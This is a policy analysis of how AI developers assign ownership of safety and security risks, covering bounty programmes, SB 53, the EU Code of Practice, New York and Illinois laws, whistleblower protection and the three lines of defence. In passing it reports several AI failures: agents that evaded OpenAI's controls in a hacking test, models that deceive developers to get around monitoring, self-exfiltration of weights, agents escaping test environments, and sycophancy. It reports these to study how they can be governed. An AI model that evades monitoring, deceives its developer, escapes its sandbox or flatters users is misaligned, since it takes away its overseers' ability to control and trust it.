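OpenAI responds to the complaint by letting its safety and security bounty teams pass reports to each other, "depending on scope and ownership". This should help with reports sent to the wrong programme, but not with those that both programmes exclude. Google argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems, and that its in-product tools collect useful details such as which model was involved. That argument is reasonable for most bad answers, but it would be more convincing for dangerous ones if Google also promised that a specialist would read them within a set time.

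Researchers can sometimes report jailbreaks to an outside bounty programme. 0DIN, run by Mozilla, pays $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks of several companies' models. But an outside programme can't fix a model, and a researcher may worry about legal trouble. Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith under its bounty policy, but doesn't clearly extend that promise to someone who jailbreaks Claude and reports it by email.

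A company could close most of these gaps by giving every serious report one tracking number and keeping the report open until a named team has accepted or rejected it on the merits. It could also publish how many reports moved between teams and how many no team accepted. Outsiders could then judge whether reports are getting lost, which they can't do from the published rules alone.

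## Who must own a risk: legal duties and management models

California and the European Union now have rules under which large AI developers report some serious accidents, so companies have less choice about how to handle these than about which team reads a bug report. The European rules also set out who inside a company should be responsible for a risk. Both sets of rules list stolen model weights, weapons and models that escape human control together, although developers usually assign these to different teams.

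Other industries kept safety and security apart. In nuclear energy, as Qi and colleagues describe, governments negotiated the two separately, so each developed its own laws and ways of sharing information. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the safety and security communities would benefit from working together more.

### California's four kinds of critical incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

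The definition has four parts. The law names no teams, so the last column is an inference from how developers divide the work.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Must harm have happened? | Who would probably see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights without permission, and death or injury results | Yes | Security staff would see the theft; the police or a hospital would see the injury |
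| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Yes | Trust and safety investigators, if a customer is responsible; otherwise often the victims |
| The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | Yes | Security or research staff for an internal agent; the customer for a released one |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No | Alignment researchers, or whoever reads the agents' reasoning |

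This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

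The first row is awkward for a company with separate teams, because security staff may know that the weights were stolen but never learn that someone used them to hurt people months later. If nobody is hurt, the theft isn't a critical safety incident, even though the developer can't get the copy back. The harm requirement was a late change. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the final amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

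That leaves deception as the only category under which the state can get a warning before anyone is harmed, and it is also the hardest to judge. No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face break-in, so it could only have qualified as deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and although the category excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, this test was designed to measure hacking. But lawyers could still argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice.

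SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, respond to critical incidents and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law requires "internal governance practices" but doesn't specify who must own these tasks. Developers that break their own frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

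### The roles in the European code

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a simpler way to show they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four legal duties behind the code's safety and security chapter: evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep models physically and digitally secure. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models.

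The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is much more specific than SB 53 about who does what. It divides responsibility into four roles:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They also manage the response to serious incidents, and they assign narrower duties to the managers below them.
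- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

The code presumes that a company with all four has met the requirement. Other arrangements are possible, and smaller companies may use simpler ones.

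Under this scheme, the head of research owns the risk from a new model, not the head of safety, and can't blame the safety team for failing to object. Under the monitoring rule, someone with the title OpenAI created in July 2026, vice president of research and safety, could own a risk but could not be the executive who monitors it. OpenAI gives the oversight role to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Its public framework names no executive as owner or monitor, though the full version may, since the public document is a summary.

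The code's deadlines for reporting to the EU's AI Office depend on the harm. A developer has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines apply even if the model's involvement is only suspected, as long as it is reasonably likely. Cybersecurity breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", so the five-day deadline applies whether a thief took the weights or the model copied itself. The code's definition of insider threats also covers hostile operations by both people and AI models.

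### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also give the office three contacts to answer the state's questions, but that role does not make the contacts risk owners.

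Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty to have a safety framework begins a year later, as do yearly independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the law's main addition to the California and New York requirements. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its framework. This is closer to a check on who is in charge than anything in the other two laws.

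Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2028 a developer discovers that thieves have copied a model's weights and used the model in an attack that injured several people. The developer must notify New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March, the EU's AI Office by 6 March and California by 16 March. If the attack injured nobody, only the EU deadline applies.

### What the laws leave out

The three state laws don't cover most of the problems that trust and safety and deployment-safety teams handle, including fraud, harassment, sycophancy and ordinary accidents with a product. They would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, because the 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and a planned shooting by a user isn't one.

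The European code goes further, requiring developers that have signed it to report a death or serious harm to someone's mental health if a model's involvement led to it, even indirectly. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could therefore count, and customer-support staff or lawyers might be the first to learn of it. But the code requires a report only after the harm, and it has no rules on which accounts moderators should close.

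The computing-power threshold leaves another gap because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Outsiders will also see little of what companies report, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

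### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

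Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing, see the reports at least once a quarter.

The law's whistleblower rules define a critical incident slightly more broadly, so that theft of weights counts if it damages property, even if it injures no one. The rules therefore cover security engineers whose job is to prevent an expensive theft. But a late amendment removed contractors, according to the California Legislature. This is a serious omission because a developer can have tens of thousands of them, as Anthropic did when its biological-weapons filters were off. Content moderators may not qualify either, because few of them work on catastrophic risks. They can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, though a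 weak response to a dangerous user may not be one.

SB 53 would probably not have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner when he sent ideas about safety to outside researchers, because outside researchers are not on the law's list of permitted recipients. It is less clear whether the law would have protected his memo to directors about weak security. The list doesn't name board members, but a court might count them as people with authority over him.

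Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but New York's act has no section on whistleblower protection. Under the European code, a ban on retaliation and anonymous surveys asking whether staff feel able to raise concerns both count as signs of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter thought existing legal protection was limited, and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for whistleblowers.

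### Three lines of defence

The four European roles closely resemble the "three lines of defence", a management model from banking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes what the model would look like at an AI company.

The first line consists of the people who build and sell the products, and who are therefore responsible for the risks. At a research laboratory, these are the project leads, then their managers, and finally an executive such as the chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility between executives, because each may rely on the other. The second line advises the first and challenges its decisions. It includes risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, ideally under a chief risk officer. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, not to the chief executive.

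The board needs reports from both the chief risk officer, who tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of audit, who tells them how far to trust that estimate. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a warning of what happens when directors lack independent information. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and then had to resign. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether auditors would have changed the outcome.

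The best argument for using the model at an AI company is that it makes somebody look for gaps. Schuett describes three ways a gap can arise: nobody is responsible for a risk, two teams each assume the other is handling it, or the responsible person lacks the time, knowledge or information to manage it. The last seems to have happened with early warnings about OpenAI's agents, because the leaders of incident response were responsible but did not know what other staff had seen.

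It isn't obvious where safety researchers belong. They could join the second line of defence, but Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid this because safety research teams rarely see themselves as risk managers. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is an exception, since it called itself a second line of defence.

Critics point to many failures of the model. Schuett summarises a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto, who found four weaknesses in banks. Banks paid the first line to make profits rather than to avoid losses. The second line was too close to the people it was supposed to challenge, and often lacked the skills to do so. The quality of the third line depended on the individual auditors. Other critics complain of cost and delay, or warn that several layers of control make everyone feel safe while nobody is really in charge.

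The most damaging criticism is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Suppose each line misses one serious problem in five. If all three check independently, together they miss fewer than one in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third lines read only the first line's reports, they can't catch anything the first line missed, so the company still misses one in five.

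There is little evidence on whether the model works, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, and further studies link internal audit to better controls and less fraud. But perceived risk is a weak measure, and fraud is a much more familiar problem than a deceptive AI model. The banks' record is also inconclusive, because regulators promoted the model after the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and failures since then may reflect poor implementation.

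AI developers had adopted little of this when Schuett wrote. Large technology companies had internal auditors who paid little attention to AI's risks to society, and the smaller laboratories seemed to have no internal auditors. Some developers still had gaps in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 25% for its arrangements for advice and challenge, and zero for an advisory committee on risk because its framework didn't mention one. The scores were based on what G42 published, so they may have understated what the company did.

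### Three ways to place safety staff

The model does not specify where safety specialists should work from day to day. A company can put them in one central department, in product and research teams, or in those teams with a separate reporting line to the board.

A central department is easy to find and hard to ignore, and it can compare risks across products. One executive can answer for all of those risks, and specialists are separated from managers who want to launch products. But the department depends on other teams for information, and it may learn of a project too late to change it. Google's security investigators had this problem with Linwei Ding. Other records at the company could have exposed his lies. Banks had similar trouble with central risk staff who didn't understand the trades they were supposed to question.

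Specialists inside a team see problems early and know what is normal. OpenAI's Model Behavior staff noticed flattery in the April 2025 update that the formal tests had missed, but they could not stop the launch. A specialist whose pay and promotion depend on the head of product has a strong reason to give way, and may come to share the team's appetite for risk without noticing. A company with one specialist in each of ten teams may also have nobody who sees a danger that spans all ten.

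The third design is meant to let specialists see research early without depending on research managers. They work beside researchers, but someone outside research sets their pay, and they can take an objection to a board committee without asking their manager. Anthropic has part of this. Under its policy, internal criticism of a risk report goes to the board even if the chief executive disagrees with it. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's personnel department warned him for writing to directors, which suggests that this channel has to be official before anyone needs it.

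This design can fail too. Colleagues may stop confiding in someone who reports to the board, which would remove the advantage of working alongside them. Directors work part-time and can't judge dozens of technical disputes a month. Auditors in other industries have often arrived too late or sided with management. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows work down and that executives can capture it.

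No study compares the three designs at AI companies, so the choice rests on cases and on analogies with banks. This evidence supports the third design for staff who judge whether a model is safe enough. Engineers who build filters and sandboxes need the separate line much less, and it would probably slow their work. A company that can't afford all this could start with two or three people who may attend any safety meeting and write directly to the board.

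### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators are another check. Schuett saw three disadvantages in ordinary outside audits: the auditors lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive research, and each audit covers only one point in time. The evaluators who began working inside OpenAI in late 2026 should do better on all three, because they stay for months and can talk to staff.

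Evaluators mainly have the right to inspect and to publish, and OpenAI can still ask them to remove confidential information. Under the known terms, no evaluator can stop a training run or delay a release, so a company can proceed with either even after a damning report.

Evaluators depend on the company for access. The European Commission defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator who needs the company's computers and permission to do the work may not meet that standard.

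From 2028, Illinois law will give auditors more secure access and independence than embedded evaluators have. It entitles auditors to unredacted documents, forbids the auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. But auditors will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework. An embedded evaluator can assess whether the framework is good enough and notice problems it leaves out. A board that relied on only one of these outsiders would miss problems the other could find.

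### Assigning three risks

The table below is a proposal for applying these ideas to three risks from the earlier cases. It follows the European rule that the executive whose work creates a risk owns it. It gives the power to stop to people on duty when the alarm sounds, because the owner may be asleep or reluctant.

| | An insider copies model weights | A customer's agent commits a crime | An internal agent leaves its test environment |
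|---|---|---|---|
| **Who detects it** | Security staff, with information from managers and the personnel department | Threat intelligence investigators, with tips from victims | Security and alignment staff, who receive the same alerts |
| **Who owns it** | The executive in charge of the systems that hold the weights | The head of product | The head of research |
| **Who may stop the activity** | The security responder on duty, by cutting off all of the person's access | The investigator on duty, by suspending the account, however large the customer | Any security or alignment responder on duty; a restart needs approval from both teams |
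| **Who reports to the state** | The chief compliance officer | The chief compliance officer, who also contacts the police if someone is in danger | The chief compliance officer |
| **When a report is due** | EU: five days if the breach is serious. US states: only if death, injury or catastrophic harm follows | EU: five days for a serious cyberattack. US states: usually only for catastrophic harm | EU: five days if it causes a serious breach. US states: if it injures someone, causes catastrophic harm or meets the test for deception |

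The head of research, who owns the risk of an agent escaping, has to fund the sandbox and monitoring beforehand and, if an agent does escape, explain to the board why they failed. If the head of security owned that risk instead, research would gain from running a risky test while security paid for containment.

The second column is the hardest to apply. A head of product will dislike it when an investigator suspends a bank's account at midnight. So the company should agree in advance how quickly someone senior will review a suspension, and protect an investigator who made a reasonable mistake.

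One person reports in all three cases because the deadlines differ and the teams can't be expected to know them. That person has to hear about an incident quickly, because New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred. If a court decided that a developer knows whatever its on-call engineers know, the deadline could pass before any executive had heard of the problem. OpenAI's planned response protocol for misalignment would list the teams that must join each response, and the list should include the compliance officer from the first hour.
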